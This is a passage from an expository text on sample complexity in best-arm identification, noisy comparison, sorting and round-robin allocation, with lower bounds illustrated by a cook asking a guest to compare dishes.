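Adding one bound per alternative worked for the three dishes because the alternatives changed different pairs. The sum can be well below the number of comparisons needed when an alternative changes several arms slightly. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) therefore combines all the alternatives in one bound.

Let w_a be the share of its questions that a method spends on arm a, so that E[N_a] = w_a · E[τ]. The lemma then becomes

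E[τ] · Σ_a w_a · d(p_a, p′_a) ≥ d(δ, 1 − δ)

for every alternative with a different right answer. The tightest of these inequalities belongs to the alternative with the smallest sum, which is the hardest one to rule out with those shares. The most that any method can do is to choose the shares that make this smallest sum as large as possible. Hence

E[τ] ≥ T* · d(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T* = max over w of min over alternatives of Σ_a w_a · d(p_a, p′_a).

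We can think of this as a game in which the learner divides the questions among the arms, then an opponent who has seen the division picks the alternative that those questions are least able to rule out. Garivier and Kaufmann state the result for finding the arm with the highest average, but the argument works for any problem in which each instance has a single right answer.

In the three-dish example, if the cook divides the questions equally among the three pairs, the opponent swaps lasagne and curry, and only one question in three provides evidence about the swap. The evidence averages 0.183 per question, so the cook needs at least 14.5 questions. The best division uses half the questions to compare lasagne with curry and the other half for the two pairs that involve pie, split in any way. This lowers the minimum to 9.6, the same as before.

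The max-min form gives a better bound when the alternatives overlap. Suppose the cook compares each dish only with a plain omelette, and wants to know which the guest chooses over the omelette more often, lasagne or curry. The true rates, which the cook doesn't know, are 75% for lasagne and 25% for curry. The two arms are lasagne against omelette and curry against omelette.

If we change one dish's rate at a time, we have to lower lasagne's to just under 25% or raise curry's to just over 75%. Each change has a divergence of about 0.549 per question, so for δ = 0.05 the cook needs at least 4.8 questions about each dish, or 9.6 in total. A harder alternative moves both rates to about 50%, with curry slightly ahead. Each rate moves only half as far, and the divergence per question falls to d(3/4, 1/2) ≈ 0.131, whichever dish the cook asks about. The cook therefore needs at least 2.65/0.131 ≈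 20 questions, about twice the total from the separate bounds.

The cook does best here by splitting the questions equally between the two dishes. If the cook spends three questions in four on lasagne, the opponent's best reply is to move both rates to 62.5%, closer to lasagne's true rate. Lasagne's rate then moves only a little, and the cook asks few questions about curry, whose rate moves more. The average evidence drops to 0.099 per question, and the minimum rises to about 27 questions.

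The second-best arm can need more samples than the best. Garivier and Kaufmann give an example with three arms whose success rates are 50%, 10% and 2%, where the best shares of samples are about 39%, 42% and 19%. They also show that, in general, T* does not split into a sum with one term for each arm.

### Finding the right proportions

The best shares depend on the true instance, which the learner doesn't know at the start. The bound doesn't include the comparisons needed to learn those shares. It also applies to a cook who has guessed the guest's preferences correctly and only has to confirm them with a method that is reliable for every guest.

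Garivier and Kaufmann show that, for small δ, finding the best shares adds very little to the total number of samples. Their method, Track-and-Stop, estimates the success rates after each answer, computes the best shares for those estimates, and samples the arm that is furthest behind its share. If it has sampled any arm fewer than about √t times after t rounds, it samples that arm first. Without this rule, a few unlucky answers could make it abandon an arm permanently.

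Track-and-Stop decides when to stop by measuring the evidence against the best-fitting alternative with a different right answer. For K yes-or-no arms, the method is δ-correct if it stops once this evidence exceeds log(2t(K − 1)/δ). As δ goes to zero, its expected number of samples divided by log(1/δ) approaches T*, the smallest limit any δ-correct method can have.

At ordinary error levels, the method still needs considerably more questions than the lower bound. In the omelette example with δ = 0.05, the evidence grows by about 0.131 per question and reaches the threshold after roughly 60 questions, against a lower bound of 20. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the same calculation gives about 223 questions against 176. The extra questions come mainly from the factor t inside the logarithm, which guards against stopping too early at any of the method's many checks. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations suggest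 that a much lower threshold, with log t + 1 in place of 2t(K − 1), would still keep the error rate within δ, but they had no proof.

### Where the argument comes from

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced change-of-measure bounds to bandit theory in 1985. They studied a learner that collects reward over T rounds and measured its regret, the expected shortfall compared with playing the best arm every time. They considered only learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every instance, which excludes a learner that always plays the same arm. For large T, a learner that meets this condition must play each inferior arm at least about log T / d(μ_a, μ*) times, where μ_a is the average reward of that arm and μ* is that of the best one.

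Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, derive this theorem from the lemma in a few lines. Their alternative instance raises the inferior arm's mean to just above the best arm's, and they apply the lemma to the event that the learner plays the raised arm in fewer than half of the rounds. This event is almost certain in the true instance, but its probability in the alternative is not much more than 1/T, because otherwise the regret would be too large. The right side of the lemma is therefore about log T instead of log(1/δ).

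Suppose a restaurant serves one of two dishes each night, and guests enjoy the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/2. For a thousand nights, Lai and Robbins's formula gives 48 servings of the second dish. But the theorem applies only in the limit as the number of nights grows, so it guarantees nothing for a thousand nights. Garivier and colleagues simulated the Thompson sampling strategy on six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Its regret stayed below the asymptotic lower bound unless the number of rounds was extremely large. The theorem also has no stopping rule or error probability, so it doesn't establish when the cook can safely name a favourite.

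In 2002, Even-Dar and colleagues studied the identification problem, in which the learner must find an arm whose average is within ε of the best. They showed that on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) samples are enough for n arms, but their matching lower bound held only for δ above 1/n. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, extended the lower bound to arbitrarily small δ and to fully adaptive methods, without a limiting argument.

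Their proof relies on the same cancellation of the learner's choices, but bounds the likelihood ratio itself instead of its average. Suppose a method samples some inferior arm too rarely on average. Then, in the true instance, there is a probability above 1/4 that the method samples that arm at most four times as often as the assumed average, the arm's results stay close to their expected share of successes, and the method selects the right arm, all in the same run. Any such record is at least 4δ times as likely in an alternative where the inferior arm is the best as it is in the true instance. The method would therefore select the wrong arm there with probability above δ, so it cannot be δ-correct.

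Controlling three events at once weakens the constants. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that each inferior arm needs log(1/(4δ))/(100ε²) samples in their hardest case, and only for δ below about 0.005. With the same two instances, the lemma gives about log(1/(2.4δ))/(2ε²), which is about fifty times more. They also prove a bound that depends on the actual success rates, with a term of order 1/(gap)² for each arm it includes. That bound can leave out some arms, such as those with very low success rates, and its constant is not explicit.

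Kaufmann and colleagues avoided the need for such typical events by using the expected log-likelihood ratio. Richard Combes and Alexandre Proutière independently introduced a similar form in the same year. The resulting bounds have explicit constants, include every arm, and apply to many kinds of distribution. But the general bound of Kaufmann and colleagues for many arms changed one arm at a time, so it had the weakness shown in the omelette example. They corrected this for two arms by changing both together. Garivier and Kaufmann did the same for any number of arms, using an idea that Todd Graves and Lai had applied to regret in 1997. Their stopping rule goes back to Herman Chernoff's 1959 work on the sequential design of experiments.

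Xu, Nguyen and Chang (2026), in *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification*, apply the argument to teams whose members choose actions at the same time without communicating. When all members see the same rewards but not each other's actions, the paper's method matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

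## How many comparisons find the best option, and how many a full ranking?

The bound of 9.6 questions for three dishes came from adding two alternatives that change different pairs, and the same addition works for any number of options K. Suppose the guest ranks the options from 1, the favourite, to K, and every answer is wrong with the same known probability ρ.

For each option i below the favourite, moving i to the top and leaving the others in order gives a new instance whose favourite is i. A δ-correct cook must distinguish this instance from the true one. The two differ only in the answer probabilities for comparisons between i and the options ranked above it in the true instance, which are the comparisons i should lose there. By the lemma, the cook must ask at least d(δ, 1 − δ)/d(ρ, 1 − ρ) of these comparisons on average.

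Each comparison has exactly one option that should lose it, so no question counts towards two of these K − 1 bounds. Adding them gives

E[τ] ≥ (K − 1) · d(δ, 1 − δ) / d(ρ, 1 − ρ).

For ten meals with ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9 × 4.82, or about 43 questions. It holds for every order of preference because all orders are equally hard at a fixed noise rate.

If the guest never errs, finding the best of K options takes K − 1 comparisons, since every option except the best has to lose at least once. When one answer in four is wrong, each of those options has to be compared with better ones about 4.8 times on average.

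In *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the same K − 1 alternatives, but apply the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality only to the option that is compared with better options least often, instead of adding the bounds. This gives (K − 1) log(1/(4δ))/d(ρ, 1 − ρ), which is 26 questions for the ten meals. The two versions agree to leading order when δ is small.

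The 1994 lower bound of Feige and colleagues is looser when answers are noisier. They first proved it for finding out whether any of K switches is on, then extended it to comparisons. In their proof, they count every answer as log((1 − ρ)/ρ) of evidence, the most that one answer can supply. The average is only 1 − 2ρ times that, because wrong answers cancel some of the right ones. For small δ, their bound is therefore too low by a factor of at least two at ρ = 1/4 and at least ten at ρ = 0.45.

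### Knockout tournaments

The cook's first idea was to keep a champion and test each remaining meal against it. If the favourite starts as champion, it has to win all nine tests, so the chance of error in each can be at most about δ/9. At ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, the cook has to wait for a lead of five answers in every test, which takes 9.9 questions per test and 89 in total, twice the lower bound. In general this method needs about K log(K/δ)/d(ρ, 1 − ρ) questions, where log(K/δ) includes a log K term because the favourite may have to win K − 1 tests.

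Feige and colleagues showed how to avoid those extra comparisons. A wrong verdict between two meals does no harm if neither is the favourite, so the cook only has to worry about tests that include the favourite. In a knockout tournament, the favourite is in about log₂ K matches instead of up to K − 1. The number of matches also halves each round, so the cook can repeat each comparison more times in the late rounds while adding few comparisons overall.

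Their tournament, which they compare to the NBA championship, has one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Round i has about K/2^i matches of 2i − 1 games each, so the whole tournament takes fewer than 3K games.

With 1,024 options, the tournament takes 3,049 games. At ρ = 1/4 the favourite wins it about 45% of the time, compared with 6% if every match is a single game. This chance hardly falls as the tournament grows, because matches in the added rounds have so many games that the favourite almost never loses one. Multiplying the number of games in every match by a constant times log(1/δ) brings the error probability below δ. For a fixed noise rate, the total number of games is then of order K log(1/δ), with no log K factor.

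A cook who stops each match at a set lead can do better than one who uses votes of fixed size. With ten meals, the first round has five matches and the later rounds have four in total. Suppose the cook requires a lead of three in the first round and five afterwards. The favourite is eliminated with probability at most 1/28 + 3/244, or 4.8%, and the tournament takes 68 questions on average, compared with the lower bound of 43.

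The cook in the opening example wanted to be right nine times in ten, and needed 171 questions with majority votes. A knockout that continues each match until one option leads by three votes in the first two rounds, and by four in the last two, meets that target with about 55 questions. No method can meet it with fewer than 29.

### The exact constant for the best option

Zhu and colleagues closed the gap between the bounds for large K in their paper on OR and MAX. If δ tends to zero as K grows, the best method needs about K log(1/δ)/d(ρ, 1 − ρ) questions on average, and the ratio of the true number to this formula tends to 1.

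Their method first draws a random sample that contains each option with probability 1/log K, and a knockout finds the best option in the sample. The cook then tests every other option against that winner, with error probability δ, and a second knockout decides between the winner and the options that beat it. Only about log K options are truly better than the sample's winner, so the second knockout is small. Almost all the comparisons are therefore spent on the one test per option, which needs evidence of only log(1/δ), not log(K/δ). The method can fail at three points, each with probability at most δ, so the total error probability is at most 3δ. Reducing it to δ adds only a constant to the evidence each test needs.

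An ordinary knockout reaches the same constant if the cook allows an error probability of δ/2^i in round i. These errors add up to less than δ. Each match in round i needs evidence of about log(1/δ) + i log 2, and the round has about K/2^i matches, so the total evidence is about K(log(1/δ) + 2 log 2), plus rounding. The extra 2 log 2, or 1.39 per option, becomes negligible as δ shrinks. It still matters at δ = 0.05, where log(1/δ) is only 3.0, and this is partly why the ten-meal knockout stays well above the bound.

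Whether a method counts as optimal depends on which quantity goes to its limit. Bandit theorists usually hold K fixed and call a method asymptotically optimal if it matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. The champion method also meets this standard, because log K becomes negligible compared with log(1/δ). But for ten meals at δ = 0.05, it takes twice as many questions as the bound, so asymptotic optimality is a fairly weak reason for a cook with an ordinary error target to choose a method.

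Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a method for finding the k best options in the harder case where the noise varies between pairs, depending on the difference between two hidden scores. They prove that the method matches the lower bound exactly in the limit as δ goes to zero. They note that an earlier elimination method has a guarantee at ordinary values of δ, but that this guarantee exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of log K.

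Finding the option in kth place is harder than finding the best. Feige and colleagues proved that it takes on the order of K log(m/δ) comparisons at a fixed noise rate, where m is the smaller of k and K − k. It takes more comparisons because the cook has to protect k options from wrong elimination instead of one. For the median, the number grows like K log K, as it does for a full ranking. Without noise, finding the median takes a number of comparisons proportional to K, far fewer than a full ranking.

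The exact constant for kth place is unknown, and *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) lists it as an open problem. The paper settles the corresponding question for switches, showing that deciding whether at least k of K switches are on takes K log(k/δ)/d(ρ, 1 − ρ) queries on average for small δ, when k is at most about half of K.

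### The cost of choosing all the questions in advance

All these methods rely on dropping losers early. A cook who has to list every comparison in advance can't do that, so the number needed rises from order K to order K².

The list has to include all 45 pairs of meals, since any two could be the guest's top two. Because answers are noisy, it also has to repeat each pair often enough to decide that pair from its own answers alone. At ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, a vote of fixed size needs nine answers, so the list must have at least 45 × 9 = 405 questions, six times the average for the knockout.

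In *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, Zhu and colleagues prove the general bound, which is of order K² log(1/δ)/d(ρ, 1 − ρ) unless the answers are almost error-free. They leave open whether the extra log K from repeating every pair equally often is necessary.

### What comparing two instances at a time misses

Suppose the cook wants the guest's full ranking of the ten meals. The natural alternatives to the true ranking each swap two neighbouring meals. Each swap changes the order of only one pair, and there are nine neighbouring pairs, so adding the bounds gives 9 × 4.82, or about 43 questions again. The combined max-min bound is no higher, because every wrong ranking reverses at least one pair of true neighbours, and the single swaps are the hardest alternatives to rule out.

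A full ranking should presumably take more questions than finding a favourite, and for large K the bound is clearly too low. With 1,000 options, the bound is about 4,800 questions, but even a guest who never errs would have to answer about 8,530, because there are 1,000! possible rankings and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain.

The bound is low because, like every bound from the lemma, it must also hold for a cook who has guessed the ranking correctly and can go straight to comparing neighbouring options. A cook without a guess has to find out which options are neighbours, and we can't measure how many comparisons that search takes by setting the true ranking against one alternative ranking at a time.

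Rényi's heuristic does account for the search. If all K! rankings are equally likely at the start, identifying the right one takes log₂ K! bits. Each answer supplies at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, because H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits of its uncertainty come from the guest's errors. An answer reaches this limit only when the cook considers the two possible true answers equally likely. At ρ = 1/4 the limit is 0.189 bits, so it takes more than five answers to learn the one bit that a single error-free answer could supply.

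Because the cook may be wrong with probability δ, the answers need not supply all log₂ K! bits. Fano's inequality gives the amount that they must supply. If a learner picks one of M equally likely possibilities and is wrong with probability at most δ, the remaining uncertainty is at most H(δ) + δ log₂(M − 1) bits. The first part is the uncertainty about whether the learner is wrong, and the second is the uncertainty about which other possibility is true if so. Hence

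E[τ] ≥ (log₂ M − H(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)) / (1 − H(ρ)).

For ranking ten meals, M is 3,628,800 and log₂ M is 21.8. With ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 20.4/0.189, or 108 questions. Since log₂ K! grows like K log₂ K, the bound for large K is of order K log K/(1 − H(ρ)). The table shows how the gap between the two tasks' bounds grows with K at this noise rate and error probability.

| Options K | Favourite: lower bound | Ranking: bound from exchanging neighbours | Ranking: bound from Fano's inequality |
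|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 43 | 108 |
| 100 | 478 | 478 | 2,640 |
| 1,000 | 4,820 | 4,820 | 42,900 |

Fano's inequality gives a weak bound for finding the favourite, though. There are only ten possible favourites, or 3.3 bits, so the bound is 15 questions instead of 43. It also barely changes with the error probability δ. For ranking ten meals, it rises from 108 questions at δ = 0.05 to a limit of 115 as δ goes to zero. Comparing instances two at a time gives a bound of 226 questions at δ = 10⁻⁶, and that bound keeps growing as δ shrinks.

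The two arguments are similar because both use a change of measure. The information that the answers supply about the ranking equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of the record under each ranking and its distribution averaged over all rankings. Fano's inequality therefore compares each ranking with this average instead of with a single alternative.

Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the bound applies to the average number of questions over all possible rankings and need not hold for each guest. A cook who starts by checking whether the guest's preferences are in alphabetical order may finish quickly with a guest for whom they are, but no method can finish that quickly with most guests. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* points out that a cook can make every guest's ranking equally hard to learn by renaming the options at random before starting.

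A simple way to rank the ten meals is to run a classical sorting procedure, replacing each comparison with a reliable test. Merge insertion sorts ten items with at most 22 comparisons. If the cook waits for a lead of six answers in each test, the total error is at most 3%, and the ranking takes at most about 263 questions on average, compared with the lower bound of 108.

### Adding one option to a ranking

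Sorting with reliable tests is inefficient when K is large. It takes about K log₂ K comparisons, each needing on the order of log K answers to be reliable, so the total grows like K log² K. Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times doesn't solve this, because with enough comparisons some of the majority votes will almost surely be wrong.

Feige and colleagues removed the extra logarithm by first studying a smaller task, placing one new option in a ranking the cook already knows. Without errors, the cook compares the new option with the middle one in the ranking, keeps the half where the new option belongs, and repeats. If one answer is wrong, all later comparisons are made in the wrong half.

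In their version, before each halving, the cook compares the new option with both ends of the current range to check that it belongs there. If an answer contradicts this, the cook returns to the previous, larger range. Most checks fail after a wrong turn and succeed after a right one, so the search is a random walk that drifts towards the correct place. If it stays in one place for long enough, the cook can trust that place. The search takes on the order of log(K/δ) steps.

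This removes a logarithmic factor because the cook needs to be sure only at the end, not at every step. Building a ranking by inserting options one at a time, with an error probability of δ/K for each insertion, takes on the order of K log(K/δ) questions.

Gu and Xu found the exact constants for the search. The best method needs on average about

(1 − δ) log₂ K / (1 − H(ρ)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / d(ρ, 1 − ρ)

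questions for large K, with d measured in bits (its value in natural logarithms divided by log 2). The first term pays for locating the option and the second for being sure of the result. The factor of 2 is there because the cook has to confirm two things, that the new option is worse than the one just above it and better than the one just below. For a ranking of 1,000 options with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the terms are 18.6 and 5.2, a total of about 24 questions, compared with 10 for a guest who never errs.

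### The price of finding and the price of being sure

Zhu and colleagues' results have the same two-part form for all three tasks. The next table gives the orders of growth, without constant factors, for δ below 0.49. In it, H means H(ρ) and d means d(ρ, 1 − ρ).

| Task | Adaptive: expected number | Non-adaptive: lower bound | Non-adaptive: enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | K/(1 − H) + K log(1/δ)/d | K²/(1 − H) + K² log(1/δ)/d | K² log(K/δ)/(1 − H) |
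| Place of a new option | log K/(1 − H) + log(1/δ)/d | K/(1 − H) + K log(1/δ)/d | K log(1/δ)/(1 − H) |
| Full ranking | K log K/(1 − H) + K log(K/δ)/d | K² + K² log K/d | K² log(K/δ)/(1 − H) |

The entries for adaptive methods are both lower and upper bounds. Their first terms don't depend on δ, so the cook needs those comparisons even for modest reliability. For the search and the ranking, the first terms come from Fano's inequality. For the best option, the first term reflects only that the cook must ask about every option at least once. The second terms come from comparing two instances and count the extra comparisons needed to make errors rarer.

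As ρ goes to zero, the divergence d grows without limit and the second terms vanish. The first terms approach K, log K and K log K, the familiar numbers of comparisons for the three tasks when every answer is correct. At larger noise rates, the two denominators stay within a constant factor of each other, so separating the two terms affects the order of growth only if the answers are almost free of error.

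These matching bounds are for the expected number of questions. If the cook has to fix the total number beforehand but can still choose each question based on earlier answers, the same lower bounds hold, but the known methods need on the order of K log(1/δ)/(1 − H) questions for the best option, log(K/δ)/(1 − H) for the search and K log(K/δ)/(1 − H) for the ranking. These numbers match the lower bounds unless ρ and δ both go to zero. In that case, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a better method exists, at least for the related problem of the switches.

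### The exact cost of a ranking

Bounds with the same order of growth can differ by a large constant factor. For a full ranking with an error probability that tends to zero, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* gives a lower bound of K log₂ K/(1 − H(ρ)) expected comparisons, which follows from the limit on the information in each answer. At ρ = 0.1 this is 1.88 K log₂ K. The best method at the time needed 6.21 K log₂ K, more than three times as many.

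Gu and Xu closed this gap in 2023. They proved that the number of questions is

(1/(1 − H(ρ)) + 1/d(ρ, 1 − ρ)) · K log₂ K

to leading order, again with d in bits. At ρ = 0.1 the two parts are 1.88 and 0.39, which gives 2.28. At ρ = 1/4 they are 5.30 and 1.26, so the constant is 6.56, and as ρ goes to zero it approaches 1, the constant for sorting without noise.

The second part comes from the K − 1 neighbouring pairs, which must all be in the right order for the cook's ranking to be correct. If each were wrong with probability 1/K, the average ranking would contain about one mistake, so the error probability for each pair has to be well below 1/K. This requires evidence of about log K per pair. Swapping one pair of neighbours at a time shows only that each pair needs about log(1/δ), because each swap compares the true ranking with a single alternative and doesn't account for how many other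 near misses there are.

The two costs add up, which is less obvious, since the same question can help to locate an option and to confirm its neighbours. Gu and Xu show that the larger cost alone is not enough, using an easier version of the task. They divide the true ranking into blocks of about log K consecutive options, and the cook doesn't know the blocks. If the cook asks about two options from the same block, the guest says so, without error. The cook only has to find the order of the blocks and the members of each.

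This easier task still requires almost all the information, so the cook needs about K log₂ K/(1 − H(ρ)) questions comparing options from different blocks. Questions within a block don't help with this task, but they are needed to order neighbouring options in the same block, and nearly all neighbouring pairs are in the same block. No question is of both kinds, so the total required is the sum of the two counts.

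"Almost all" applies to very large K. For a million options split into blocks of 20, the order within the blocks accounts for about a sixth of the total information, so the constant is only a rough guide for rankings of realistic length.

Gu and Xu's method uses the same division. The cook draws a random sample of about K/log K options, sorts it, and uses it to cut the ranking into sections. A quick noisy search assigns each remaining option to a section, with an error probability of 1/log K. The cook then sorts each short section very reliably, finds any options in the wrong section, and inserts them again. Few options are misplaced, so reinserting them adds few comparisons.

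Inserting the options one by one can't reach this constant. Each insertion requires confirming two neighbours, so the second part of the comparison count doubles and the constant at ρ = 0.1 is at least 2.67. Many of these confirmations are wasted, because a later option often belongs between two that the cook has already carefully compared.

Some of these results limit or achieve an expected number of questions, and others a number fixed in advance.

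| Result for ranking, ρ = 0.1 | Multiple of K log₂ K | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* | 1.88 | expected |
| Method with a fixed total, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* | 6.21 | fixed |
| Method with flexible stopping, revised version of the same paper | 3.77 | expected |
| Lower bound, Gu and Xu | 2.28 | expected |
| Method, Gu and Xu | 2.28 | fixed |

Gu and Xu's method never exceeds its total number of questions, and they show that no method can do better even on average. For a single pair, stopping once the answers are clear enough could cut the number of questions by up to a factor of four, but for a long ranking it saves nothing to leading order. The cook can still leave an easy pair early and spend the saved questions on a harder one. Over thousands of pairs, though, the lucky and unlucky runs balance out, so the total is almost the same for every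 guest.

This balance is enough when the allowed error δ shrinks slowly as K grows. If δ is far smaller than 1/K, a fixed total number of comparisons must also be large enough to handle very rare runs of misleading results. When Zhu and colleagues compared the bounds in 2023, it was still unknown how the smallest sufficient total depends on δ.

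## How many comparisons are needed when the outcome depends on several people?

Learning one person's full ranking requires ordering every neighbouring pair in it correctly. When several people divide a set of items, the outcome depends on everyone's ranking, but usually on only part of each. The number of comparisons needed then depends on which preferences could change the outcome.

In round-robin allocation, n people take turns in a fixed order, each picking their favourite remaining item until all m items are gone. Sports leagues use it to assign players to teams. If people value a set of items at the sum of the separate values, the allocation is fair in the limited sense that anyone who envies another person's share would stop envying it if one particular item were removed.

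Li, Manurangsi and colleagues (2024) study how many queries are needed to find the final allocation without knowing people's preference lists, in *Complexity of Round-Robin Allocation with Potentially Noisy Queries*. Each query asks one person to choose between two items, and errors are independent with a fixed rate ρ, as before. If repeating a question always repeated its error, one error about the first person's two favourites could make the allocation wrong. An arm is now a person together with a pair of items, so 10 people and 100 items give 49,500 arms.

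### An allocation by hand

Suppose two guests, Ana and Ben, take turns choosing from four leftover dishes. Ana ranks them lasagne, curry, pie, soup, and Ben ranks them lasagne, pie, curry, soup. Ana goes first and takes the lasagne, Ben takes the pie, Ana takes the curry, and Ben gets the soup.

Some of these preferences don't affect who gets which dish. Ben's opinion of lasagne doesn't matter because Ana takes it before Ben's first turn. If soup were Ben's favourite, Ben would take the soup first and the pie second, and would still go home with the same two dishes. But if Ben liked curry best, Ben would take it, and Ana would end up with pie instead. The outcome would also change if Ana's favourite were pie or soup, because Ana would take it on the first turn.

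In general, moving an item to the top of a person's list changes the allocation if that person doesn't already receive it and nobody takes it before that person's first turn. The people who choose earlier still make the same first picks, so the item is available at that turn.

We can count these person-item pairs exactly. For the person in position i, we exclude the i − 1 items that earlier people take in the first round and the items that person i receives. These two sets do not overlap. Over all n people, the first kind of exclusion adds up to n(n − 1)/2 and the second to m, so the number of pairs left is

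nm − n(n − 1)/2 − m = (n − 1)(m − n/2).

For Ana and Ben this is 1 × 3 = 3, as we found by hand. Since n is at least 2 and m is at least n, the number is at least nm/4.

### Every person, nearly every item

Each person-item pair that satisfies the condition gives an alternative instance for the change-of-measure lemma, in which that item moves to the top of that person's list and everything else stays the same. The original and alternative instances differ only in that person's answers about that item, so the cook must ask that person about that item at least d(δ, 1 − δ)/d(ρ, 1 − ρ) times on average.

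Li and colleagues add these requirements over at least nm/4 pairs. A question to Ana about pie and soup involves two items, so it may count towards two of the requirements, and they divide the sum by two:

E[τ] ≥ (nm/8) · d(δ, 1 − δ) / d(ρ, 1 − ρ).

For 10 people and 100 items, with ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, this is 125 × 4.82, or about 600 questions.

The division by two is unnecessary. Moving pie to the top of Ana's list changes only the comparisons between pie and the dishes Ana prefers to it, which are the ones pie should lose. As in the bound for the best option, only one item should lose each comparison, so no question counts twice. Removing the division doubles the constant, giving nm/4, and raises the bound to about 1,200 questions.

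Using the exact number of pairs improves it further:

E[τ] ≥ (n − 1)(m − n/2) · d(δ, 1 − δ) / d(ρ, 1 − ρ).

The example has 9 × 95 = 855 pairs, so the cook needs at least 4,125 questions on average. This bound holds for every set of lists, not only the hardest ones.

The round-robin bound is close to the bound for finding each person's favourite separately. Finding one person's favourite among 100 items takes at least 478 questions, while the first person's share of the round-robin bound is 90 × 4.82, or 434. Each person receives only ten items, but the cook also has to ask about nearly all the others, because any of them might have been that person's first choice.

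Counting the possible outcomes gives a weaker result here. There are 100!/(10!)¹⁰ ways to give ten items to each of ten people, so identifying one of them takes about 307 bits. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of about 1,540 questions.

The sum over favourites still leaves out some necessary questions. For Ana and Ben it gives 3 × 4.82, or 14.5. But if Ana preferred curry to lasagne, Ana would take the curry and Ben the lasagne. This alternative changes only Ana's answers about lasagne and curry, and none of the three requirements covers that comparison. Adding a fourth requirement for it raises the bound to 19.3.

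### When many close calls must all be right

The first bound doesn't apply if the cook knows that everyone has the same list, because moving an item up one person's list would make the lists differ. Li and colleagues use this case to prove a second bound, even though it seems much easier because the cook can ask anyone any question. The second bound grows faster than the first when there are few people and many items.

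Suppose two people share a list of 100 items. The cook knows which two items hold places 1 and 2, which two hold places 3 and 4, and so on, but within each pair either order is equally likely. The first person should get the better item of each pair, so the cook's allocation is correct only if all fifty judgements are.

Reversing one pair at a time gives a lower bound of 4.8 questions per pair, or 241 for all fifty pairs. This bound is too low for the same reason as the bound for a full ranking that came from exchanging neighbours. A cook who was 95% sure of each pair would get all fifty right only 7.7% of the time. To be 95% sure of the whole allocation, the cook has to be about 99.9% sure of each pair.

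To account for this, the second proof bounds the chance of an error directly. After t answers about one pair, the evidence is strongest if all t answers agree. Even then, the probability that they are all wrong is

ρᵗ / (ρᵗ + (1 − ρ)ᵗ) ≥ ρᵗ/2.

So whatever the answers, the cook misjudges the pair with probability at least ρᵗ/2. Answers about one pair give no information about the others, so, given the record of questions and answers, the chance that every judgement is right is the product of the chances that each one is right.

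The cook may divide the questions unevenly among the pairs, and the total is random, so the proof has to find enough pairs with few answers. Write the expected total as qm. By Markov's inequality, the actual total is at most 2qm in at least half of all runs. In any such run, at least m/4 of the m/2 pairs receive no more than 8q answers each, because otherwise the total would exceed 2qm. The chance of judging all the pairs correctly is then at most

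(1 − ρ^(8q)/2)^(m/4) ≤ exp(−mρ^(8q)/8).

These runs make up at least half of the total, so a δ-correct cook can be wrong in at most a fraction 2δ of them. Solving for q gives

E[τ] ≥ m log(m / (8 log(1/(1 − 2δ)))) / (8 log(1/ρ)).

For small δ, log(1/(1 − 2δ)) is about 2δ, so at a fixed noise rate the bound is of order m log(m/δ). The expectation is an average over the possible lists, so at least one list needs this many questions. The argument also works for more than two people, because neighbours in a shared list always go to different people.

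The order of growth is the useful part of this result, since the constant is very small. For 100 items with ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives only 43 questions, while reversing one pair at a time gave 241. The proof weakens the bound a lot by treating every answer as if it agreed with the others and ignoring half of the pairs. A cook who continues each comparison until one item leads by six or seven answers needs about 640 questions.

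### What remains between the bounds

Together, the two lower bounds are of order

nm log(1/δ) + m log(m/δ)

at a fixed noise rate. For the upper bound, the cook can learn each person's whole list with a noisy sorting method, allowing an error probability of δ/n per person, and then carry out the allocation. Li and colleagues show that this takes on the order of nm log(m/δ) questions.

The lower and upper bounds have the same order if the number of people is fixed, because the second term of the lower bound then matches the upper bound. They also have the same order if δ is at most some fixed negative power of m. For example, if δ = 1/m, then log(m/δ) is twice log(1/δ). The bounds differ in order when δ stays fixed while both m and n grow. In that case, if n is at least about log m, the lower bound is of order nm and the upper bound is of order nm log m.

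In actual numbers, the difference can be much larger than these formulas imply. For 10 people and 100 items, the cook could run a separate knockout for each pick among the items still left, for a total of 4,950 matches. If every match continues until one item leads by nine answers, the total error probability is below 3% and the process takes about 89,000 questions, compared with the lower bound of 4,125. Reusing answers from earlier knockouts would reduce the number of questions, but it is unclear by how much.

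Without noise, sorting every list is wasteful. The cook can instead divide each person's list into bands of n items, from the best band to the worst, without ordering the items inside a band. This takes on the order of m log(m/n) comparisons per person. At each person's turn, the cook finds the best remaining item in their highest non-empty band, which adds about nm comparisons over the whole allocation. The total is of order nm log(m/n), which is less than nm log m when there are many people.

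Li and colleagues found no way to keep this saving when the answers are noisy. All m picks have to be right, so each can be wrong with probability at most about δ/m, and finding the best item in a band then takes log(m/δ) questions per item. To save anything at this stage, the bands must be much smaller than n. But the division into bands also has to be right for all n people, and even if noisy division takes as few questions as they conjecture, it saves questions only when the bands are much larger than n. They therefore think the simple sorting method may already be optimal, but nobody has proved a lower bound that would settle it.

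### Asking for values instead

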